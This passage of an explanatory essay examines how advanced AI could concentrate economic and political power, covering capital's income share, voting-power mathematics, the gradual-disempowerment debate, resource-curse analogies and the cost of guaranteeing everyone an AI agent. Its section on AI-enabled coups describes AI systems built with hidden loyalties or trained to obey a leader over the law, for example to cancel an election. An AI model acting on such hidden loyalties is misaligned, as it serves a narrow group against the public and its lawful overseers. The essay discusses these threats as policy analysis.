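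Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but disputes that the share must approach 100 per cent. It could rise from 30 to 70 per cent and stop. For it to approach 100 per cent, either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new savings however much of it exists. Scarce land or energy could prevent capital from earning that much. So could progress in AI, because each new generation makes the old equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value a year. At that rate, an owner of $100,000 of chips has to earn $30,000 from them in the first year to break even.

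Albrecht's objection implies a limit on the share of income that goes to capital as a whole, but not on how much of that capital some investors could come to own. If capital's share stopped at 70 per cent, investors with higher returns could still grow richer faster than other investors. Workers would keep a substantial income, though, and could save part of it.

### Rules that protect a lead

Taxes can close a growth gap, so people who are pulling ahead have a reason to spend money on keeping taxes low. Suppose a group earns 8 per cent a year, pays a quarter of that in tax and reinvests the rest, while everyone else's resources grow at 3 per cent. The group's resources then grow 3 percentage points faster than everyone else's. If the group gets its tax abolished, the gap widens to 5 points, and a group that started with 10 per cent of all resources would hold half of them after 44 years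 instead of 73.

Trammell and Patel describe an old and widespread worry that the rich will push policy in their own favor, but they offer no measurements. They also expect automation to make redistribution easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their income to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

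The main obstacle they see is that capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the second country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, which they think rapid automation might allow, this would take less than a year. A government could then lose much of its tax base before it finishes negotiating a common tax with its neighbours, even if most of its voters want one.

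## When does a relative loss become a concentration of power?

People who fall behind have suffered only a relative loss as long as they can still block or reverse the decisions that matter most to them. Power is concentrated once a small group can make those decisions and nobody else can stop or undo them. This can happen quickly even if the group's share of resources grows slowly. Both sides of the main dispute about gradual disempowerment accept that ordinary people could lose their say in this way, but they disagree about whether the people at the top would stay in control.

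### Five tests

Suppose a property company has such good AI agents that it ends up owning 40 per cent of a city's rented flats. Its tenants have lost influence to it. Whether the company has concentrated power depends on what the tenants and the city council can still do.

| Test | Only a relative loss | A concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Can people block a decision? | The council can stop the company from demolishing a building | The council depends on the company's taxes and never refuses it anything |
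| Can they leave? | Other landlords have empty flats | The other landlords let the company's software choose their tenants |
| Can they act together? | A tenants' union can organise a rent strike | The company's agents settle with tenants one by one before a strike can begin |
| Can they reverse the outcome? | The next council can cancel the company's contracts | The contracts run for 50 years and the city can't afford to break them |
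| Does the company need them? | It loses money on empty flats | It would earn more by replacing the flats with a data centre |

The definition of power concentration depends on whether people can block and reverse decisions. The other tests help predict whether they will keep those abilities. For example, a tenant who can move out doesn't control the company that owns the flat, but a company that wants to avoid empty flats has a reason to listen to them.

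It can be hard to tell whether people could still reverse an outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people no longer have a realistic way to restore it, and notes that this could happen in a prosperous society. Handing many decisions to AI isn't enough, since people may still be able to replace the system. But even if they have a legal right to replace it, using that right may not be realistic. For example, a city that dismissed its planners ten years ago can't easily do without the software that took over their work.

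Powerful people have always needed many others to cooperate with them. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could carry out projects of that size without convincing anyone else that the work is acceptable. A post with the same title on the forum LessWrong adds that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could work slowly. Since these checks were never designed, nobody is responsible for replacing them.

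The post also uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. Having one kind often doesn't bring the others. A senior FBI official may struggle to get rich or famous, and a very rich company can lose in court. So an economic lead is not yet a concentration of power, but it becomes more dangerous if money can easily buy the other kinds.

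### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that power can harm people even if nobody uses it. He says one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in the other's choices. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives a cruel order, but he could give one tomorrow, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the liberty that Pettit and like-minded philosophers value most as independence from arbitrary power. According to another entry, earlier republicans thought freedom meant "not being stood over by anyone, even a benevolent and protective despot".

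Imagine two tenants who each pay $1,000 a month. One has a lease that a court will enforce. The other's landlord can raise the rent or evict her whenever he likes, though he has never done either. Rent statistics would show no difference between them. But the second tenant may put up with a broken boiler because she doesn't want to annoy her landlord.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that people lose freedom only to the extent that interference is likely. If the landlord will almost certainly never evict his tenant, she is almost as free as her neighbour. The objection is reasonable because hardly anyone is completely safe from other people's power, but it weakens over long periods, when the landlord could change his mind, sell the building or die.

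Hadshar has a similar worry about AI. She told 80,000 Hours that a chief executive who took over the world might give everyone the vote out of principle, but that she doesn't want to find out. Even under a generous ruler, someone who can vote only because the ruler allows it would fail the tests for blocking and reversing.

### How a slow gain in votes can bring a fast gain in power

Shareholder votes are a simple case in which power grows faster than ownership. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power by the probability that the voter is pivotal. If voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order, the pivotal voter is the one whose votes give the coalition a majority. This probability is called the Shapley–Shubik index.

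Suppose one investor holds a share w of the votes, and thousands of tiny investors hold the rest. When the large investor joins a coalition, the tiny investors already in it hold some share x, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − w. The large investor is pivotal if x is less than half but x + w is at least half, so x has to lie between 1/2 − w and 1/2. This range has length w, out of a possible 1 − w, so the large investor's power is w/(1 − w). The formula works for w up to 1/2, where the large investor decides everything.

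| Large investor's share of votes | Power under majority rule | Power if decisions need two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% | 43% |
| 40% | 67% | 56% |
| 50% | 100% | 67% |

Under majority rule, an investor gains 14 points of power by going from 10 to 20 per cent of the votes, and 33 points by going from 40 to 50 per cent. If the investor's holdings grow 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the first increase takes 27 years and the second takes 14. Anyone tracking only the investor's share of the votes would see steady growth and might be surprised by how suddenly the other investors lost their power.

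A two-thirds rule slows this down, but it also lets anyone with more than a third of the votes block every proposal. The rule can therefore protect small investors from new decisions while stopping them from undoing old ones.

The index assumes that every order of voters is equally likely, which ignores alliances. If the other investors always vote together, an investor with 40 per cent has no power. If they are disorganised, the index probably understates the large investor's power. Suppose 1,000 small investors each vote by tossing a coin. About half will vote each way, so an investor with 20 per cent of the votes will win practically every time. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites evidence that the index tends to underestimate the largest shareholder's influence in real companies, and advises against using it for such cases.

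The result doesn't apply directly to national elections, where a rich person has one vote like everyone else. It is more relevant to policy fights in which influence depends on spending. Even there, it leaves out the power to decide which questions come to a vote.

### Would the winners stay in control?

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI is aligned, gradual disempowerment mostly leads to a concentration of power among humans. If human labour loses its value, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. AI systems might earn wages, but companies could copy the systems so cheaply that wages would fall to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Capital owners would also still be the ones paying for films, news and other culture, even if AI produced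 all of it.

Davidson expects officials and executives to keep control too. They could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose it, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it. He thinks everyone could in principle lose power despite aligned AI, but guesses this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that people own property only as long as a state enforces their rights. Davidson pointed out that this is already completely true. But a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, while someone who depends on shares or a pension has no other income. This is a good reason to doubt that small shareholders would stay secure, but a weaker reason to doubt that billionaires would, since they can hire lobbyists and move their money abroad.

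Kulveit also doubts that formal authority will keep bringing real power. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Monarchs used to have a large say in what to collect and how to spend it, but now they have practically none. Similarly, AI-run institutions could collect income in people's names without letting them decide how to use it. Another participant in the discussion objected that Britain's kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they feared the same. The example therefore shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but not that the ruler could lose that power without noticing.

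Kulveit and Davidson disagree most deeply about whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit expects it to serve the government as an institution, so that a president would end up signing whatever it prepared. If it obeyed the president personally instead, a republic would become a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist that. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

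Davidson's view seems stronger if every AI system has someone who can still redirect it. An executive who can give new instructions hasn't lost control just because AI does all the work. Kulveit's view becomes more plausible when thousands of officials share authority and no single person can redirect the system. He adds that in culture, money may not protect even the rich, because what people read shapes what they want. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

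People without capable AI lose out in both accounts, but the dispute matters for their choice of allies. If Kulveit is right, executives and officials have a selfish reason to help stop the process, whereas many of them would gain from letting it continue if Davidson is right.

### Coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe a faster, deliberate route to concentrated power. They identify three main dangers: AI systems that are loyal to a leader instead of the law, hidden loyalties that a developer builds into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. For example, a head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally, then use it to cancel an election, which human soldiers might refuse to help him do.

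A coup breaks the law on a particular day, so people know what has happened and whom to resist. Power can also concentrate gradually through steps that are all legal, such as a merger, a round of layoffs, or a contract to run the benefits office. Davidson is more worried about coups because they would concentrate power more completely, and because he expects a gradual process to leave people time to understand it and respond. Hadshar gives more weight to wealth and to people's ability to understand what is happening, which fast change or deliberate confusion could weaken. She is most concerned about combinations of these, since a group that has already become very rich could seize power more easily.

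Better alignment doesn't prevent either route. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if aligned AI became powerful enough to dominate humanity, whoever controlled it could take over in any way they liked. Researchers disagree about which route matters most. *New 80k problem profile* introduces Hadshar's overview as an interim attempt rather than a consensus.

### States that stop needing their citizens

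*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) describes how power could become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, it compares a state funded by AI with one funded by oil, and predicts that the AI-funded state would have less reason to pay for schools, roads or unemployment benefits. It bases the comparison on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and more poverty than countries with diverse economies.

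Oil money doesn't always lead to neglect, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute such differences to how much rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because it could detect plots early and fight uprisings with drones.

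Norway is the main reason for optimism. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Hadshar offers another possible explanation, that Norway depends less on oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of its government's revenue, compared with roughly 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets a similar share of its revenue, about a third, from mining, and most of its people live in extreme poverty. The quality of institutions must therefore matter a good deal. Nobody knows whether good institutions would survive if 90 per cent of revenue came from AI.

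*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will remain able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections either. She imagines parties choosing candidates with the help of AI from big technology companies, and the candidates competing to offer the best handouts, while a few very rich people decide foreign policy and investment. By the five tests, citizens in this scenario could still replace their representatives but could not block or reverse the most important decisions.

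### If everyone grows richer

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI could create great abundance and unprecedented freedom, but describes a radical concentration of the economy as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

The argument that abundance makes relative losses harmless is right in many cases. If tenants can still move, organise and vote, a richer landlord may do them no harm. The argument is much weaker once they can't, because they then have no way to make sure they stay rich. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that neither greed nor competition between states stops at some level of wealth.

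Suppose people live on a government payment of $100,000 a year, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the government cuts it. The chance of at least one cut in 30 years is 45 per cent. Wages can be cut too, but workers can strike or look for another employer. Hadshar argues that people on handouts have no such leverage, since the government loses nothing if they refuse to cooperate. They could still have leverage if their votes counted, or if a constitution protected the payment and independent courts enforced that protection.

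### Warning signs

Experts are worried, but we can't tell from their forecasts how close the transition is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Those who rated power centralisation put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 18 per cent, or 11 per cent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. But the survey's definition of power centralisation also covered unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anyone to lose the ability to block or reverse a decision.

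Government revenue is easier to observe. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5 per cent of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift towards the revenue pattern of oil states. Norway shows that such a shift isn't enough by itself, so it would be more alarming if spending on schools and health care fell at the same time.

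Another sign of concentrated power is the share of world income that goes to the largest organisations. According to Hadshar, no company earns as much as 1 per cent and no country earns more than a quarter. If one AI company reached several per cent and kept growing faster than the rest of the economy, other organisations would find it increasingly hard to refuse its terms.

It also matters who can use the strongest models and who decides this. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* points out that Anthropic's restriction of Mythos let a few private actors decide who could prepare for a serious threat. Such a restriction is more worrying when it lasts longer or when no court or regulator can overrule it.

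Inside governments, one could count the people who must agree before the state evicts a family, stops a benefit or arrests someone. If that number falls towards zero, officials lose the ability to prevent an abuse by refusing to take part. The instructions given to government AI also matter, because a system that must follow the law can refuse an illegal order from a president.

Perhaps the best sign of whether power has become concentrated is whether powerful organisations still lose votes and lawsuits. In November 2026, New York's council voted to ban surveillance pricing over Uber's objections, and two months earlier a court had again refused to let Amazon block Perplexity's shopping assistant. Such defeats show that other people can still limit what these companies do, provided that the companies obey. It would be a bad sign if the largest AI companies stopped losing, or if their losses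 no longer changed anything.

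## Would giving everyone capable AI prevent the loss?

Giving everyone a capable AI agent would prevent some of the loss, mostly in tasks where the agent only has to be good enough, such as claiming a benefit or answering an eviction notice. It would help less in a direct contest with a company, because the company could respond by buying more AI. A $20-a-month plan for every American would cost about $82 billion a year. Giving everyone as much AI as the heaviest users have would cost more than the world produces in a year.

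### What the proposals would guarantee

In May 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to TechSpot. He said people would own "part of the productivity", as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. In February 2025 he wrote about a similar "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025).

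The right to resell makes this closer to a basic income than to equal access to AI. Suppose each slice is worth $20 a month. A tenant who is behind on the rent will probably sell theirs, perhaps to the company that runs the landlord's agents. The tenant would be $20 better off but still have no agent. A ban on resale would avoid this, but people who don't want AI would get nothing.

Frazier objects that Altman's version would give one private company too much control. He wants Congress to create a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of tokens for every American. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified AI companies, and people could use them for legal help, translation or whatever else they needed. Someone who disliked one company's assistant could use the allowance with another certified company.

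Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* compares a guaranteed AI agent to a public defender. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, suggests vouchers modelled on Sweden's for schools. They would be generous for legal representation, health care choices and democratic decisions, but wouldn't cover a dispute about a parking space. He also considers giving everyone a basic amount of computing power to spend as they like, because otherwise officials have to decide which needs are essential. He expects the cost to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

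Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, warns in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'* that falling prices alone won't close the gap. In *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026), a speech in Brussels, he called for openness in data, computing power and models, so that a few companies can't control who builds on them. He said closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open ones were cheaper and often comparable. His explanation was that developers who build on one company's technology find it hard to switch. Such openness doesn't guarantee anybody an agent, but it could make agents cheaper and let people leave a bad provider.

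Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released a public model called Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and published the weights, the code and documentation of the training data. No company can take Apertus away from its users, and anyone can check how it was trained. But it was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and someone still has to pay to run it as an agent.

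### What public bodies have bought so far

Most public schemes so far are for students. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, set out to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers a chatbot and training in how to use it. California State University agreed in early 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months, or about $1.80 per person a month, for a university version of ChatGPT for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff.

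The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Altman and Britain's technology secretary had discussed giving the whole country ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. That is about £2.40 per person a month if it covered a year. The talks did not lead to a deal. In India, OpenAI itself offered a free year of its Go plan from November 2025. It can start or stop such an offer without a parliament's approval.

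Such low prices make some commercial sense. Only about 3 per cent of American consumers pay for AI. If 10 million people pay $20 a month, the companies collect $2.4 billion a year, while a national contract covering 340 million people at $1.80 per person a month would bring in $7.3 billion a year.

But a provider can charge $1.80 a month only if most people hardly use the service. An agent working on the building dispute described earlier cost $30, or nearly 17 months of payments. A scheme that persuaded everyone to hand real work to agents would have to pay much more per person. The number of people covered also doesn't show how many use the assistant or whether it improves their position.

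### A minimum is affordable and parity is not

A minimum guarantees everyone an agent of a certain quality but lets some people have better ones, which parity would rule out. The table shows what each would cost for 340 million Americans.

| What each person gets | Cost per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 monthly plan | $240 | $82 billion |
| A $200 monthly plan | $2,400 | $816 billion |
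| $1,500 of AI a month | $18,000 | $6.1 trillion |
| $2,400 of AI a day | $876,000 | $298 trillion |

The first total is a little less than the United States spends on food stamps, and the second is somewhat less than it spends on defence. The third would take about a fifth of the American economy. It uses Uber's limit for each employee, which the company introduced after spending a year's AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026). The last total, based on what OpenAI's median researcher uses, is about two and a half times the world's output. Counting only 230 working days reduces it to $188 trillion.

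These totals use list prices and include babies. If the government paid only for people who used the service, and half of the country's roughly 267 million adults did, the $20 plan would cost about $32 billion a year. But even people who already pay can run short. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) writes that he found ChatGPT so useful for research and programming that he ran out of tokens.

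Falling prices do much more to give everyone a minimum level of AI than to bring parity. The $2,400-a-day budget is 3,650 times the price of a $20-a-month plan. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the work that budget buys today will cost $20 a month in about four to five years, but OpenAI's researchers will presumably be using something better by then.

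The efficiency formula from the strategy-stealing argument shows what a minimum could still achieve. Suppose people without capable AI hold 90 per cent of all resources but get a hundredth as much influence from each dollar as their rivals, which gives them 8 per cent of the influence. If a free AI agent raises their efficiency to a tenth of their rivals', their share rises to 47 per cent. If the rivals then double their own efficiency, it falls to 31 per cent. People are still much better off with the minimum, but the government has to keep improving it to preserve the gain.

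Sharp and colleagues call such a minimum "universal basic agency". They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which people need whatever they want from life. On this view, justice requires that everyone have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people have better ones. They don't specify how good it must be. A fixed number of tokens would be a poor definition, because the same tokens could get people less of what they need as other people's agents improve. A better definition might specify outcomes, such as being able to contest a refused insurance claim without help.

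### What electricity and lawyers achieved

In 1935, the Rural Electrification Administration began making low-interest loans to cooperatives that built power lines to American farms. The number of farms with electricity doubled within five years. The economists Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found in 2015 that the loans raised crop output and productivity. Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini found in 2020 that rural counties that got electricity early grew faster for decades.

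Electricity didn't have the same effect everywhere. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered subsidised or free connections to households in 150 Kenyan communities. Their 2020 study found no meaningful effect on the households' economic position, health or education in the medium term. People who can't afford appliances have little use for a power line. According to Axios, AI could be even harder to spread than electricity because of the "know-nots" described earlier.

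Lawyers are also a closer comparison to AI than electricity is, because how well AI works for one person may depend on what others have. A tenant's AI agent may get worse results if the landlord buys a better one, whereas a farmer's milking machine works just as well if a neighbour buys two.

In 2017 New York became the first American city to guarantee legal help to low-income tenants facing eviction. The best evidence on how lawyers affect tenants' cases comes from two small randomised trials in Massachusetts, led by the legal scholar James Greiner. In one, all the tenants could get coaching on filling in court forms, and lawyers also offered to represent a randomly chosen group. About two thirds of the tenants offered representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of the others. In the second trial, at a different court, the offer made no statistically significant difference.

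The coaching resembles what a free chatbot provides, and the lawyer resembles an agent. If the first result carries over to AI, a guarantee that covers only chat would miss much of the benefit. Lawyers also seem to matter in other courts. Frazier cites a finding that immigrants with a lawyer are 35 percentage points less likely to be deported, although people with stronger cases may find it easier to get a lawyer.

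A right to counsel can make evictions slower and more expensive, and landlords may respond by raising rents or refusing riskier tenants. In the economist Boaz Abramson's simulation of San Diego's housing market, a right to counsel increased homelessness by about 15 per cent for this reason, while rental assistance reduced it. Free AI agents that delayed every eviction could have the same effect, even if each tenant who used one was better off.

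Lawyers can protect tenants partly because tenants already have rights that a judge has to apply. A landlord who hires five more lawyers still can't evict someone for a reason the law forbids. Nobody applies such rules to a negotiation over next year's rent, so the landlord can use a better AI agent to win back whatever the tenant gained from a free one. The effects measured in court therefore probably overstate how much free agents would help people in a market.

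### If companies and states have agents too

Jan Kulveit argued in June 2025 that personal AI representatives would help but wouldn't solve gradual disempowerment. In his made-up example, people have 60 per cent of the world's agency, and corporations and states have 20 per cent each. If people alone got representatives, their share would rise. But he finds it strange to expect that everyone will have a loyal AI while AI companies and governments have none. Their AIs could also be far more powerful, because they can spend more on computing power.

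Large companies already have better lawyers than the people who sue them. Kulveit thinks AI will make the imbalance worse. At the moment, a clever customer can sometimes outsmart a corporation because both sides have to think with human brains. Corporations also lose information and make slow decisions because they divide their thinking among thousands of employees. AI systems that share everything they know would have less of this problem. A corporation may therefore gain more than a person does by handing its thinking to AI.

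Even if everyone had equally capable AI representatives, customers' agents would still face the coordination problem described earlier, because they don't share one goal as a company's agents do. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

In the online discussion that followed, one participant replied that AI representatives of people with similar values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. Krier expects the same. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a bargaining group and name one price for letting a factory pollute more. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could find many customers with the same complaint and organise them to leave a service together.

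This is convincing for tenants who all want lower rent, but less so when any member can hold out for more. Suppose a developer needs the consent of all 100 homeowners in a street. Each can ask for an extra $10,000 and hope that the others will be reasonable. Krier's solution is software that collects everyone's private minimum and makes the developer a single offer. However fast it is, though, the software can't detect whether people have exaggerated their minimum. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when everyone must agree voluntarily, the chance that a worthwhile deal goes through can approach zero as the group grows. A majority vote would solve this, but it would force the deal on the homeowners who voted against it.

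Another participant pointed out that giving everyone equal AI wouldn't make them equal, because many of the best strategies for making money need money to start with. Krier acknowledges a related problem in bargaining. Suppose a factory offers two neighbours $500 each to put up with its noise, and their identical agents both advise that the factory would pay $2,000 in three months. The neighbour with savings waits, but the other has rent due on Friday and takes the $500. Cash would help the poorer neighbour more than a better agent would.

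One commenter was less worried and compared people in a rich society with aligned AI to well-kept pets. Being kept that way would protect people from hunger, but a pet can't block or reverse its owner's decisions.

In the most ambitious reply, someone proposed that the state run an AI representative for every citizen. The representatives would be equally powerful, each would hold its own citizen's values, and they would all debate under fixed rules. The same person thought this would work only if the government banned private rivals, because otherwise rich people would buy smarter and faster agents and reckless people would let theirs act without supervision. But the design would put every representative under the state's control, and a government that could quietly retrain them would have little reason to fear an election.

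### Who pays, and who sees the conversations?

Frazier suggests two sources of money. One is a charge on the revenue of the largest AI companies. A 10 per cent charge would cover the $82 billion plan only once those companies earned $820 billion a year from AI. They would pass some of the charge on to their customers, which would make a large landlord's AI agents slightly more expensive and so narrow the gap a little.

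The other source is the Universal Service Fund, which pays for phone and internet access in rural areas, schools and low-income homes. The law behind it requires affordable service throughout the country (ACLU, 2025). The fund spends $8 billion to $9 billion a year. Spending all of it on AI would buy about $2 of AI per person a month, and some recipients would lose the connection they need to use it.

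Either way, a later government could end the programme. The Affordable Connectivity Program took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of 23 million American households until its money ran out in 2024. An FCC commissioner called its end a major blow, according to Lightwave's *FCC Commissioner Anna Gomez says broadband policy should emphasize affordability and scale*. In June 2026 the FCC's chairman announced a review of E-Rate, which subsidises internet access for schools and libraries, and Bode (2026) fears that he intends to cut it. People who had come to rely on a free AI agent for their taxes, appeals and job applications would lose more than the households that lost the internet discount.

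Control over the assistant matters as much as the money. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that buys from a single provider may become locked in and weaken competition. Frazier's system avoids these problems, but officials would still decide which companies to certify. They could use that power well by refusing to certify an assistant that takes commissions from sellers. They could also threaten to drop a company because its assistant was effective at helping people challenge the government.

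This conflict is unavoidable, because many people would use a free agent against a public body that had refused them a benefit or a visa. Public defenders face the same conflict, since the state pays them to oppose its own prosecutors. The arrangement works tolerably well where defenders have enough funding and answer to their clients and professional rules instead of to the government. A free agent would need similar independence.

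An agent that handles someone's debts, illnesses and political letters also has information that no government should be able to look up. One solution is to make the allowance work like cash. The government checks that a person is eligible, then signs their monthly digital vouchers without seeing the serial numbers. The cryptographer David Chaum invented this technique, called a blind signature, in the 1980s. The person spends the vouchers with any certified company, which checks the signature and claims the money. The government learns how many vouchers each company received but not who spent them.

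This hides the payment but not the conversation, which the company may store and may have to hand over under a court order. Krier wants users to have complete control over the profile an agent builds of them. That is easiest with a model that runs on the user's device, but today such models are weaker than those in data centres.

### Should there be a limit on the strongest users?

A minimum amount of AI loses value when rivals buy more, so a government could also limit how much those rivals use. Sharp and colleagues warn that capping the power of AI agents could hold back innovation, and that redistributing computing power could take it from large projects that benefit everyone. A government that acts early doesn't yet know what harm it is preventing, but if it waits, the strongest users may be too well established to restrain.

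A general cap would be hard to enforce as well. Nobody outside a company can see how many agents worked on a letter before it went out, and the company could run them in another country. Limiting what the agents send is easier. A housing court can restrict each side to ten pages. The landlord could still use a better model to decide what goes in those pages, but couldn't overwhelm the tenant with long filings. A council could accept one comment per resident on a planning application, however many the developer's agents could write.

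Limits of this kind become more useful if everyone gets an agent. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and sign contracts, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would gain overall. If 340 million people get a free AI agent, public offices may need to limit everyone to the same number of submissions, like the cap on job applications described earlier.
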